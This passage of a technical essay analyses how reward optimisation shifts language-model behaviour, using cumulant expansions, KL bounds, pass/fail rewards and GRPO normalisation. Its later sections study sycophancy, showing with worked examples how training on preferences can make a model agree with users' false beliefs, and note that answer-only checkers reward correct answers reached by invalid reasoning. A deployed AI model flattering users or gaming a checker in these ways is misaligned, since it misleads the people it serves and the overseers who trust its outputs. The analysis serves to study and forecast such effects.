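| 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.429 | 0.300 | 0.379 | 0.427 |
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 0.68 | 1.00 | 2.15 | 0.68 | 1.41 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | 6.70 | 9.00 | 0.90 | 3.66 | 8.12 |

At 1 nat, the actual gain is more than three times the prediction from t and about one and a half times the prediction from KL. Adding the skewness term brings the KL prediction within 3% of the gain, and adding the next term brings it to 2.16. The same two corrections help much less when t is known, because the series is then t + t² + t³ + … and its first three terms add up to only 1.46.

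The KL series does better because, near t = 1, the gain grows without limit over a short interval of t, which a polynomial in t cannot match. The KL divergence also grows without limit over that interval, so the gain rises smoothly as a function of distance. The next term in the KL series is also small for this reward, because 3k = 18 and 4g² = 16 nearly cancel.

At t = 1, the tilted policy no longer exists. The factor exp(t·r) exactly offsets the decline of the density, leaving a flat function over an infinite range, which cannot be normalised. An exponential policy with a given gain incurs a penalty of gain − log(1 + gain), so the training objective equals log(1 + gain). This always increases with the gain, so there is no best policy. Lowering the KL coefficient from 2 to 1.1 raises the optimal gain from 1 to 10, and lowering it to 1 removes the optimum.

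A real language model has a highest-scoring reply, so its tilted policy exists at every t. But if the rewards follow an exponential curve for most of their range, the result beyond t = 1 depends almost entirely on where that curve ends, and ordinary samples contain little information about the endpoint.

A fixed KL budget still limits the gain here, but the limit grows roughly in proportion to the budget rather than to its square root. When the tails are heavier than exponential, a fixed budget no longer limits the gain. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) explains that policies arbitrarily close to the base model can then have arbitrarily large mean rewards.

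### Left-skewed rewards

With negative skewness, the variance of the reward shrinks as optimisation proceeds, and the covariance prediction is too high. Reverse the previous example: the best possible score is zero, and replies fall short of it by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 1. The skewness is now −2 and the excess kurtosis is still 6. The same calculation gives

gain = t/(1 + t),

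which can never exceed 1, the distance from the old mean to the best score. The prediction from t is 10% too high at t = 0.1, or 0.004 nats, and the prediction from KL is 10% too high at 0.039 nats. These thresholds are close to those for positive skewness, but the later behaviour is quite different. At 1 nat, the actual gain is 0.84, and the KL form predicts 1.41, which would put the average reply above the best possible one. Reaching that distance takes a tilt strength of 5.3, which is also the gain that the known-t form predicts.

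Left-skewed rewards occur in practice. In *AdaBoN*, Raman, Asi and Kale (2025) examined twelve pairings of a language model with a reward model. The reward distributions for individual prompts were mostly smooth, with a few peaks and sometimes noticeable skewness. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the reward model ArmoRM, they were left-skewed on the vast majority of prompts. The researchers tested a method that draws more candidate replies for prompts where extra candidates seem likely to raise the top score. For this pairing, the method beat an even split of the same number of samples in 54% of comparisons at the median, against 60% and 62% for Qwen with the other two reward models. The researchers attribute the difference to the skewness, which makes an even split close to optimal.

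*BEACON* (2025), a paper on when to stop sampling replies, found that the rewards for an individual prompt are often approximately normal. Occasionally, though, most replies scored highly and a few scored much lower. Those few can account for much of the variance. Light optimisation removes them, which raises the reward quickly but leaves little variance to exploit. A developer who extrapolates from the initial rate will therefore greatly overestimate further gains.

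There is also evidence of positive skewness, but for a different population of outputs. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question such as what the greatest thing ever is. All the score distributions had a long right tail, with most tokens scoring poorly and a few scoring far above average. These distributions weight every token equally, whereas the covariance prediction weights each answer by how often the base model produces it. If the base model already favours sensible words, its reward distribution could be much less skewed, or skewed to the left.

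### When further terms help

Adding terms for skewness and kurtosis works at small tilt strengths but can fail at larger ones, as the left-skewed exponential shows. For known t, its series is t − t² + t³ − …, and the table gives the successive approximations.

| Gain in mean reward | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Covariance prediction | 0.500 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
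| With the skewness term | 0.250 | 0.000 | −2.000 |
| With the skewness and kurtosis terms | 0.375 | 1.000 | 6.000 |
| KL form | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0.929 |
| KL form with the skewness and kurtosis terms | 0.333 | 0.499 | 0.664 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.072 | 0.193 | 0.432 |

Each additional term multiplies the error at a given t by t and reverses its sign. The corrections therefore reduce the error below t = 1, leave its size unchanged at t = 1, and increase it beyond that. This limit comes from t = −1, where optimising for low scores would leave no normalisable policy, although nothing unusual happens to the policy at t = 1. A power series around zero converges equally far in both directions, so the long lower tail limits the series even though optimisation moves away from that tail.

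Within the radius of convergence, the forecast becomes accurate with enough terms, but adding any single term can make it worse. The series for the three-score example converges up to about t = 2.4, yet at t = 1 adding the t³ term made the forecast for headers worse. The later terms nearly cancel the t³ term, so the good agreement after the t² term was partly luck.

Comparing the sizes of successive terms helps show when the corrections are useful. When t is known, the kurtosis term is as large as the skewness term at u = 3|g/k|. In both exponential examples, this happens at t = 1, which is exactly the radius of convergence. For the most skewed prompt in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with g = −0.75 and an excess kurtosis of 1.19, it happens at about u = 1.9. Well below that point, the corrections are probably useful. At u = 1, the covariance prediction is a gain of 1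 standard deviation, the skewness term reduces it to 0.63, and the kurtosis term raises it to 0.82. The last two estimates differ enough that the third decimal place means little, and probably the first does too.

With a negatively skewed reward, a forecast that stops at the skewness term also peaks and then wrongly falls, as in the earlier example with a skewness of −0.5. The peak is at u = 1/|g| in the known-t form and at x = 3/|g| (4.5/g² nats) in the KL form.

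Skewness and kurtosis also describe some distributions poorly at any sample size. Raman and colleagues found that a skew-normal curve, which adds one skewness parameter to the normal, fitted worse than a smoothed histogram for most pairings. In *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), rewards for replies to individual school-level mathematics problems consistently had two peaks. The researchers fitted each distribution with two normal curves of different widths, using 1,024 replies per problem in their illustrated cases. They suspect that reward models separate replies into two groups because the models are trained on pairs labelled as preferred and rejected. Optimisation first moves probability from the lower group to the upper one and then works within the upper group. The second stage depends on the variance within the upper group, which the overall skewness and kurtosis do not reveal.

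### Why high cumulants are hard to estimate

The cumulants also have to be estimated from samples, and higher cumulants depend more heavily on rare replies. Suppose rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, except that one reply in 1,000 scores ten standard deviations above the mean. These rare replies add about 0.1 to the variance, 1 to the third cumulant and 9 to the fourth. A sample of 500 replies has a 61% chance of containing none of them, and the reward will then look normal from its estimated skewness and kurtosis.

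Even without such outliers, the noise grows quickly with the order of the cumulant. With 1,000 samples from the exponential reward, the standard error is 9% of the true value for the variance, 23% for the third cumulant and 57% for the fourth. These errors matter little at small t, where the higher terms are small, but powers of t multiply them at larger t, where the forecast depends most on those terms.

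For a nearly normal reward, the standard error of the skewness is about √(6/n) with n samples, and that of the excess kurtosis is about √(24/n). With 16 replies to a prompt, these are 0.6 and 1.2. An error of 0.6 in the skewness changes the predicted gain at u = 1 by 0.3 standard deviations. It takes about 500 replies to distinguish a skewness of −0.22 from zero at two standard errors.

Averaging over prompts helps considerably, because the average gain at a common t depends only on the average cumulants within prompts. Wang and colleagues used 200 prompts with 16 replies to each in their training forecasts. With those numbers, the standard error of the average skewness falls to about 0.04 for similar, nearly normal prompts. The estimator must correct for small-sample bias, and the forecast applies to the average, not necessarily to any one prompt.

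Samples can be even scarcer when the spread being measured is disagreement among several reward models about one reply. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* calculates that with five models, even the variance has a relative standard error of 71%, and recommends using no terms beyond the variance for small groups.

### A precedent in physics

Physicists have used the same expansion since Robert Zwanzig introduced it in 1954 to calculate free energies, which determine, for example, whether a material is more stable as a solid or a liquid. They simulate a simple reference system and compute how its free energy would change if the energy of each configuration changed by ΔU to match the system of interest. The answer is

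−T · log(average of exp(−ΔU/T) in the reference system),

where T is the temperature in units of energy. The logarithm is K(t) with −ΔU as the reward and 1/T as the tilt strength. Physicists commonly stop at the variance. Since the derivative of K(t) is the mean reward, stopping there is equivalent to using the covariance prediction for the reward.

In *Free Energy Perturbation Theory at Low Temperature*, Greeff (2020) tested this truncation by also computing the third-order term. For liquid copper, the ratio of the third-order term to the second-order term was about 0.12 when Greeff adjusted the reference system to each temperature. With a fixed reference, the ratio grew from 0.01 at the lowest temperature to 0.46 at the highest. For solid aluminium, using 100 configurations at each temperature, the ratio was 0.13 at 300 kelvin and 0.04 at 900 kelvin. Greeff concluded that stopping at second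 order introduces an error of at most a few thousandths of an electronvolt per atom.

The same ratio means a larger error for reward optimisation. In K(t), the ratio of the third-order term to the second-order term is g·u/3, but the relative error in the predicted gain is g·u/2. A ratio of 0.12 would therefore correspond to an error of about 18% in the gain, so an approximation that is good enough for a free energy can be too inaccurate for predicting the shift in a mean.

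The third-order check can be very noisy. In Greeff's measurements for aluminium, the standard errors were 0.39 and 0.28, several times larger than the ratios. Greeff recommends using the second-order result and computing the third-order term only to monitor convergence, because statistical error grows with the order. The same advice applies to rewards, but a check this noisy can detect only a large failure.

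Other applications show the same dependence on distance from the reference. *Equilibrium binding energies from fluctuation theorems and force spectroscopy simulations* (2016) simulates pulling a bound particle out of an energy well. The series converged quickly when the pulling was slow but increasingly poorly as it got faster, and deeper wells increased the error. *Agnostic calculation of atomic free energies with the descriptor density of states* (2025) notes that free energy differences must be very small in practice for the expansion to converge.

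For systems where both energies are quadratic, Greeff derives every term of the series and an exact condition for convergence. In one dimension, the change in stiffness must be no greater than the original stiffness. The same limit applies to the earlier example of a normally distributed output with a quadratic reward. Its series stopped converging at t = 0.5, where the reward adds exactly as much curvature as the base distribution had.

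Physicists can improve convergence by choosing a reference system close to the one they want. A developer usually cannot choose the base model to suit the reward, but can stop partway through training, draw new samples and measure the covariance again. For the exponential reward at t = 0.5, the actual gain is 1, and a single forecast gives 0.5. Forecasting to t = 0.25, measuring the new variance and then forecasting the rest gives 0.69, which removes less than half of the error.

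## Pass/fail rewards: rare successes and saturation

Developers who train models on mathematics or programming often need no reward model. A program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the base model passes only 1% of the time, this reward has a skewness of 9.8, so by the thresholds for skewed rewards the covariance prediction fails almost at once. However, the base success rate p determines the whole reward distribution, so the exact result is about as easy to compute as the prediction.

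### The S-shaped curve

Tilting multiplies the weight of every correct answer by exp(t) and leaves the weight of every wrong answer alone. After normalising, the success rate is

q = p·exp(t) / (1 − p + p·exp(t)).

The variance of the reward is p(1 − p), so the covariance prediction is p + t·p(1 − p).

| Success rate | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 5 | t = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1%: exact | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% | 97% |
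| p = 1%: predicted | 2.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 8.9% |
| p = 10%: exact | 23% | 45% | 94% | 99.7% |
| p = 10%: predicted | 19% | 28% | 55% | 82% |
| p = 50%: exact | 73% | 88% | 99.3% | 99.97% |
| p = 50%: predicted | 75% | 100% | 175% | 250% |

For small p, the exact rate is an S-shaped function of t. While successes are rare, the denominator stays close to 1 and the rate grows exponentially, like p·exp(t). The curve is steepest where the rate passes 50%, at t = log((1 − p)/p), and then flattens towards 100%.

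The prediction is far too low for rare successes because the covariance grows so much. At p = 1%, the variance of the reward starts at 0.0099 and rises about 25-fold, to 0.25, by the time half the answers are correct. As the success rate approaches 100%, the variance shrinks towards zero, as the covariance for headers did in the three-output example, and the prediction eventually becomes too high. The predicted success rate reaches 100% at t = 1/p, which is 2 for p = 50% and 100 for p = 1%. If p is at least 50%, the prediction is too high at every positive t.

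Equivalently, tilting multiplies the odds of success by exp(t), which adds t to the log-odds. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses this to calculate the tilt needed for a 90% success rate. It is 4.4 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time, 2.2 if it succeeds half the time, and zero if it already succeeds 90% of the time. Dymetman therefore recommends choosing a target success rate instead of a KL coefficient, because the same coefficient has very different effects on different base models.

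### A ceiling on distance and a limit on the series

For a pass/fail reward, the KL divergence of the tilted policy from the base model depends only on the two success rates:

KL = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

At p = 1% and t = 5 the divergence is 2.1 nats. A developer who knew this and used the KL form of the prediction would forecast a success rate of 21%, which is better than 6% but only about a third of the true value.

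As t grows, q approaches 1 and the divergence approaches log(1/p), which is 4.6 nats for p = 1% and 0.69 nats for p = 50%. In this limit the policy is the base model with all wrong answers removed and the correct ones left in their original proportions. Dymetman and *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) both show that, among policies that always succeed, this one is closest to the base model. The KL divergence of an ideal tilt therefore cannot exceed log(1/p), and if training moves a policy further than that on some prompt, tilting cannot account for the extra distance.

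The cumulant series runs into a separate limit. Here K(t) = log(1 − p + p·exp(t)), and the expression inside the logarithm is positive for every real t, so the exact curve is smooth everywhere. For complex t, however, the expression can be zero. This happens when exp(t) = −(1 − p)/p, and the solutions nearest to the origin are t = log((1 − p)/p) ± iπ. A power series converges only as far as the nearest such point, so the radius of convergence is

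√(log²((1 − p)/p) + π²).

The radius of convergence is π (about 3.1) at p = 50%, and grows slowly as p falls, to 3.8 at p = 10% and 5.6 at p = 1%. Even within this radius, the series can be of little use. At p = 1% and t = 5, the covariance prediction is 6%, and adding further terms one at a time gives 18%, 37%, 60%, 78% and 87%. The forecast passes the correct value, about 60%, and keeps rising before it eventually turns back. Since the exact formula needs only p and t, there is no reason to use the series for the success rate itself.

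### Features that accompany success

All correct answers have the same score, so tilting multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, q/p. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) makes this point in its analysis of binary rewards. The factor is 60 at p = 1% and t = 5, and it cannot exceed 1/p. Tilting does not change how likely correct answers are relative to each other, and the same is true of wrong answers.

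Now take any feature f, with average f₁ among the base model's successes and f₀ among its failures. Only the mixture of successes and failures changes, so the shift in f's average is exactly

(q − p) · (f₁ − f₀).

Suppose a model checks its work in 40% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and p is 1%. At t = 5, the share of replies with a check rises from 20.2% to 32%. It can't exceed 40%, however strong the tilt. These figures are the same whether or not checking helps the model succeed, because the tilt acts only on the score.

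The covariance of f with the reward is p(1 − p)·(f₁ − f₀), so the covariance prediction is off by the same factor for every feature on a given prompt. If length shifts twice as far as covariance predicts, so does the use of headers. The prediction therefore gets the direction of each shift and the ratio between any two shifts right at every tilt, even where it gets their sizes wrong by a factor of ten. A developer who knows the new success rate can skip the series and use the exact formula, which requires only the feature's averages among the base model's successes and failures. Because a pass/fail reward has only two scores, a feature that has no covariance with it never shifts, so the earlier example of jokes that occur mainly in the best and worst replies cannot arise here.

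An undesirable feature can also accompany success. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) points out that a checker that looks only at the final answer does not verify the reasoning behind it. If a tenth of the base model's correct answers rest on invalid steps, so do a tenth of the tilted policy's. But correct answers are now more common, so the share of all replies that reach a correct answer by invalid reasoning rises in proportion.

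Real training does change the mixture of correct answers. Dymetman illustrates one reason with a model that writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and passes if the first and last are the same. The policy being trained chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it cannot learn to match the last token to the first in general, but it can learn to copy the previous token. The three sequences with all tokens equal account for about half of the base model's passes, and an ideal tilt would leave that share unchanged. After training at t = 5, they made up 97% of the policy's output, and at t = 10 a single sequence did.

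Something similar happens in language models. Yu and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six versions of reinforcement learning, and every trained model they could report on had lost some of its variety of correct solution strategies. They used one training run per setting, so their results are only weak evidence about which version loses most.

The KL divergence can measure such departures. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits any policy's divergence from the base model into three parts: the formula above for the two success rates, a part for changes among successes, and a part for changes among failures. For the ideal tilt, the last two parts are zero. Suppose that p = 1% and that the base model gives one particular correct answer once in 10,000 attempts. A policy that always gives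 that answer has a divergence of 9.2 nats. Removing only the wrong answers would achieve the same perfect success rate with a divergence of 4.6 nats.

### Many prompts with different success rates

Prompts in a training set vary in difficulty, and each has its own S-curve. The average success rate is the average of these curves, which generally differs from the curve for the average prompt. For example, if the base model succeeds 1% of the time on half the prompts and 50% on the other half, its average success rate is 25.5%, but that average doesn't follow the S-curve of a single prompt that starts at 25.5%.

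| Average success rate | t = 1 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact average of the two curves | 38% | 80% |
| Prediction from covariance within prompts | 38% | 90% |
| Prediction from covariance pooled over prompts | 45% | 120% |
| Exact formula applied to the average p | 48% | 98% |

The pooled variance is larger than the average variance within prompts by the variance of p between prompts, which optimisation cannot exploit. Using the average p in the exact formula also gives too high a result whenever success rates differ, because q is a concave function of p at any positive t. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly warns that training algorithms that need the normalising constant must use the success rate for each prompt under the policy that produced the samples. A global average generally estimates something else. The within-prompt prediction is accurate at t = 1 partly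 by luck, since it is too low for the hard prompts and too high for the others.

For other features, pooling can give the wrong sign. Suppose half the prompts are hard, with p at 10% and replies averaging 600 words, and half are easy, with p at 90% and replies averaging 200 words. Within each prompt, correct replies are 50 words longer than wrong ones. Over all replies, length has a negative covariance with success, and at t = 0.1 the pooled covariance predicts that replies become 7.6 words shorter, when they actually become about half a word longer.

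Even a covariance computed correctly within each prompt can predict the wrong direction at high t, because hard prompts contribute little at first and much more later. In the earlier example, with success rates of 1% and 50%, suppose that correct answers to the hard prompts include a check 30 percentage points more often than wrong answers do, while correct answers to the other prompts include one 10 points less often. At t = 1, the share of replies with a check falls by 0.9 points, close to the predicted 1.1. At t = 5, the predicted fall is 5.5 points, but the share rises by 6.4. Sampling is unlikely to give much warning, because at a success rate of 1% there is an 85% chance that 16 replies include no correct one, which makes it impossible to estimate how the prompt's successes differ from its failures.

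### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO is a common choice for tasks with automatic checkers, and its division of rewards by their standard deviation within each group of replies rescales the tilt strength. In a large group the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the effective tilt strength is

t / √(p(1 − p)).

This is 2t at p = 50%, 10t at p = 1% and 32t at p = 0.1%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the result for GRPO without its usual clipping of updates, adding a small constant under the square root to avoid division by zero.

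The p in this formula is the success rate of the policy that produced the samples. It changes during training, while the KL penalty still refers to the original model. The effective t on a hard prompt therefore falls as the model gets better at it. Take p = 1% and t = 0.5, and suppose the optimiser reaches the exact optimum before drawing each new batch of samples. The first round has an effective t of 5.0 and raises the success rate to 61%. This makes the standard deviation much larger, so the second round has an effective t of 1.0 and the rate drops to 2.7%. The rate then moves to 18%, then 3.6%, and eventually settles at 6.8%, where the effective t is 2.0. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the rate would be 1.6%.

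This resting point is an optimum of a different objective. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that with pass/fail rewards, GRPO's division makes training maximise 2·arcsin(√q) instead of the success rate q. More generally, if training rewards an increasing function U(q), the best policy is still a tilt, with effective strength t·U′(q). *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds such a tilt when the goal is at least one success in k attempts. U′(q) is then k(1 − q)^(k−1), which strongly favours hard prompts. With k = 8 and t = 1, a prompt with p = 1% reaches 14%, compared with 2.7% when the objective is q itself, while a prompt with p = 50% reaches only 51%, compared with 73%.

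Dividing by the standard deviation gives every reward variance 1, but the same t still moves the model further on hard prompts. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, calculate that the KL divergence between the base model and the optimum is then t²/2 for every prompt, to leading order. The next term contains the skewness, which is very large on hard prompts. In the first round at t = 0.5, the leading term is 0.125 nats, while the exact divergence of the tilted policy is 0.11 nats at p = 50% and 2.1 nats at p = 1%.

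Similar caution applies to reward variance as a measure of how much a model can learn from a prompt. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses it to justify training on prompts of intermediate difficulty, and states that the divergence from the base model to the optimum is at least p(1 − p)t²/2 for undivided rewards. This expression is a leading-order approximation, not a lower bound, since at p = 50% and t = 1 it gives 0.125 nats and the exact value is 0.120. At p = 1% and t = 5 it gives 0.12 nats and the exact value is 0.86, so at high tilt the variance greatly understates how far the model can move on a hard prompt.

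Their filtering did improve accuracy, and small groups may be part of the reason. If all replies in a group fail, the rewards are identical and the group provides no signal. At p = 1%, this happens to 92% of groups of eight. When a group of eight contains a single success, its standard deviation is 0.33 instead of the 0.10 in the large-group formula, so dividing by it magnifies the reward much less. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the exact average size of the update for any group size. By its formula, dividing by the standard deviation in groups of eight multiplies the weight of a prompt with p = 1% by 1.4 relative to one with p = 50%. In very large groups, it would multiply the relative weight by five.

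Bay and Yearick also applied their formulas to measured success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. With groups of eight, 44% of groups would provide no signal. The division would increase very hard and very easy problems' combined share of the total update from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulated training run, the division raised success on the hardest prompts, which barely improved without it. That simulation gave each prompt its own adjustable success rate, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts.

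Tests on language models have found smaller effects. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school-level mathematics for 80 steps. Two runs without the division, and without GRPO's adjustment for reply length, reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4%, against 52.6% for the standard method. The difference was no larger than the variation between runs. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also found that the division neither helped nor harmed results for mathematics with pass/fail rewards, although removing it improved results with noisy scores from a reward model. But average accuracy is a weak test of the effective t, because gains on hard prompts can offset smaller gains elsewhere.

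Mroueh trained a model with half a billion parameters on school-level mathematics at t = 10 and tracked its success on individual prompts. The average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The rate quickly reached 100% on some prompts and oscillated on others, as the recursion allows, but it hardly moved on prompts with an estimated base rate of zero. But at t = 10 the effective tilt is at least about 20, which should raise even a base rate of one in a million to 99.8%. Either the base model had practically no chance on most of the remaining questions, or training stopped far short of the ideal tilt. Mroueh attributes the remaining gap between the observed and predicted success rates to computational and statistical errors.

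## Agreement with users' false beliefs: when the shift changes direction

On a single prompt with a pass/fail reward, the covariance prediction can be wrong about the size of a shift but not its direction. If the reward has three different scores, the predicted direction can be wrong too. An example comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to endorse a user's belief even when the belief is false. Shapira and colleagues set out to explain why sycophancy often increases after training on human preferences.

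### The exact shift for a yes-or-no behaviour

Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and let f be 1 if the model's answer agrees with it and 0 if the answer corrects it. Suppose the base model agrees with probability p. Let m₁(t) be the average of exp(t·r) over its agreeing answers and m₀(t) the average over its correcting ones. Because f has only two values, the exact shift, Cov₀(f, exp(t·r)) / Z(t), reduces to

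p(1 − p) · (m₁(t) − m₀(t)) / Z(t).

Agreement therefore rises if m₁(t) is larger than m₀(t) and falls if it is smaller. For small t, exp(t·r) is about 1 + t·r, so this amounts to comparing the two groups' mean rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the covariance between agreement and reward, averaged over prompts, is positive, then average agreement rises for t in some range just above zero. The theorem doesn't specify the length of that range.

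As t grows, the exponential gives more weight to each group's highest-scoring answers. In the limit, all the probability goes to the group that contains the highest-scoring answer overall, regardless of the groups' mean scores.

Shapira and colleagues also note that the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base model is confident of its answer whatever the user believes, and they expect this to remove the effect. That protection weakens as t grows. Tilting multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁(t)/m₀(t), a ratio that doesn't depend on p. If agreeing answers always score one point higher than correcting ones, a 1% base rate of agreement becomes 60% at t = 5, just as a 1% success rate does under a pass/fail reward.

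### A reversal with three scores

Shapira and colleagues construct a counterexample to the idea that the mean gap settles the direction at every t. Put numbers into it as follows. Agreeing answers always score 1. Correcting answers score 0, except for 1% of them, which score 10. The mean rewards are 1 and 0.1, so agreement is favoured by 0.9 points. The exponential averages are

m₁(t) = exp(t) and m₀(t) = 0.99 + 0.01·exp(10t).

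If the base model agrees half the time, the covariance between agreement and reward is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The table compares the exact share of agreeing answers with the forecasts.

| Share of agreeing answers | t = 0.1 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 52.1% | 53.4% | 53.1% | 40.0% | 1.2% |
| Covariance prediction | 52.3% | 54.5% | 56.8% | 61.3% | 72.5% |
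| With the t² term | 52.1% | 54.0% | 55.6% | 58.2% | 60.1% |
| With the t² and t³ terms | 52.1% | 53.7% | 54.5% | 52.9% | 18.2% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.006 | 0.038 | 0.157 | 1.28 | 5.13 |

Agreement peaks at 53.6% when t is 0.24, then declines, and drops below its base rate at t ≈ 0.39. By t = 1 it has almost disappeared, while the covariance prediction is nearly 75%. The excellent corrections grow from one answer in 200 to nearly all of the output.

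The reversal comes early. The standard deviation of the reward is 0.84, so at t = 0.39 the product tσ is about 0.32, which would normally count as light optimisation. But the policy is already 0.44 nats from the base model, a distance that a normally distributed reward would reach at tσ = 0.94. Using this distance makes the forecast worse. The KL form of the prediction gives 75% agreement when actual agreement is back to 50%, because the rare high scores have increased the distance and the formula counts that increase as extra movement in the original direction.

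Swapping the two groups gives a more worrying case. Suppose correcting answers always score 1, and agreeing answers score 0 except for 1% that score 10, perhaps because they flatter the user with unusual skill. Correcting answers now have the higher mean score. Light optimisation therefore reduces agreement, to 46.4% at t = 0.24, and a developer who checked only at that point would conclude that the reward discourages sycophancy. With further optimisation, agreement rises to 60% at t = 0.5 and 98.8% at t = 1.

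### What the second-order term can and cannot catch

The t² term of the series contains the joint cumulant k(f,r,r), the average of the feature's deviation times the squared deviation of the reward. For a yes-or-no feature, the deviation f − p is 1 − p on a share p of the answers and −p on the rest, so

k(f,r,r) = p(1 − p) · (M₁ − M₀),

where M₁ and M₀ are the mean squared distances of the two groups' rewards from the overall mean. The group whose rewards lie further from the overall mean, in either direction, gains from this term.

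In the original example, the overall mean reward is 0.55. Agreeing answers all lie 0.45 from it, which gives M₁ = 0.2025. For correcting answers, M₀ = 0.99 × 0.55² + 0.01 × 9.45² = 1.1925. The difference is −0.99, and to second order the shift in agreement is

0.25 · (0.9·t − 0.99·t²/2).

The correction has the right sign, but this expression does not return to zero until t = 1.8, more than four times the true crossing time. At the true crossing, it still gives 57% agreement.

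The log-odds show where the rest of the effect comes from. Each group has its own version of K(t), namely log m₁(t) and log m₀(t), and the log-odds of agreement change by the difference between them:

log m₁(t) − log m₀(t) = t·(μ₁ − μ₀) + t²·(v₁ − v₀)/2 + t³·(c₁ − c₀)/6 + …

Here μ, v and c are the mean, variance and third cumulant of the reward within each group. The direction of the shift therefore depends only on the two groups' reward distributions, not on how common each group is. Stopping after the variances again puts the reversal at t = 1.8. Adding the third cumulants moves it to 0.61, the fourth to 0.45 and the fifth to 0.40. The estimate of 1.8 is unreliable because the series converges only up to t = 0.56. The correcting answers' reward is ten times a pass/fail reward with a 1% success rate, so the radius of convergence is a tenth of what it would be for the unscaled reward.

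In other cases, the variances settle the question. If the reward is normal within each group, all higher cumulants are zero and the second-order formula for the log-odds is exact. Suppose agreeing answers score half a point higher on average with a standard deviation of 1, and correcting answers have a standard deviation of 1.5. The reversal comes at

t = 2 × 0.5 / (1.5² − 1²) = 0.8.

If both groups are equally common, the policy is then 0.52 nats from the base model, and covariance predicts 60% agreement. The example has no extreme outliers and requires only that corrections vary more in quality than agreement does. This is plausible, since a correction can be a curt denial or a careful explanation.

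A developer can also rule out a reversal without estimating any cumulants, by checking whether one group's rewards are higher at every percentile. If they are, that group's average of exp(t·r) is higher at every positive t, because the exponential is an increasing function. All three examples fail this test, since the group with the lower mean has the better top answers. The test is hard to apply because samples give poor estimates of the highest percentiles.

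### How preference data create the gap

In RLHF, a gap in mean reward probably comes from the human comparisons. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. If raters prefer the first answer 60% of the time, the difference is 0.41 points, and if they prefer it 99% of the time, the difference is 4.6 points.

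Shapira and colleagues pair every agreeing answer with every correcting one and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the reward model fits the preferences perfectly, this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers. If the fit is imperfect, they give a threshold above which the mean reward is certain to favour agreement. For example, if the reward model's preference probabilities for these pairs are wrong by 2 percentage points on average, and all the probabilities lie between 5% and 95%, the threshold is 0.02/(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.42, equivalent to raters preferring the agreeing answer about 60% of the time in every pair. Below the threshold, the fitted rewards can favour correction even when the average log-odds favour agreement. In their example with four answers, the raters' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 but the fitted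 rewards favour correction by 0.07.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower mean reward than correcting answers, because an average of log-odds is sensitive to rare, lopsided losses. Suppose that nine tenths of agreeing answers beat any correcting answer 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but their mean reward is 0.09 points lower. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist no matter how high a win rate is required.

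They leave the example there, but tilting its rewards produces another reversal. The mean gap is negative, which predicts that agreement falls. But it is negative only because of the bad tenth, and optimisation soon discards those answers. Agreement rises above its base rate once t passes 0.095, and a base rate of 50% becomes 57% at t = 1, where covariance predicts 48%. The second-order formula works well here, putting the reversal at t = 0.084. Its accuracy depends on t times the distance of the rare answers' scores from the mean. That product is about 0.4 at this reversal, small enough for a few terms to approximate the exponential, whereas it was 3.7 in the three-score example.

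Raters may favour agreement because they like answers that seem supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and that independent raters would therefore produce less sycophantic reward models.

Other evidence suggests that the bias varies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded the answers in three collections of human preferences, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences in favour of validation were often on prompts where agreement was appropriate, so averaging over all prompts would overstate how much raters reward agreement with false claims.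 The relevant covariance must be measured on prompts where the user is wrong, and its sign can differ between those prompts.

### Measuring the gap in public reward models

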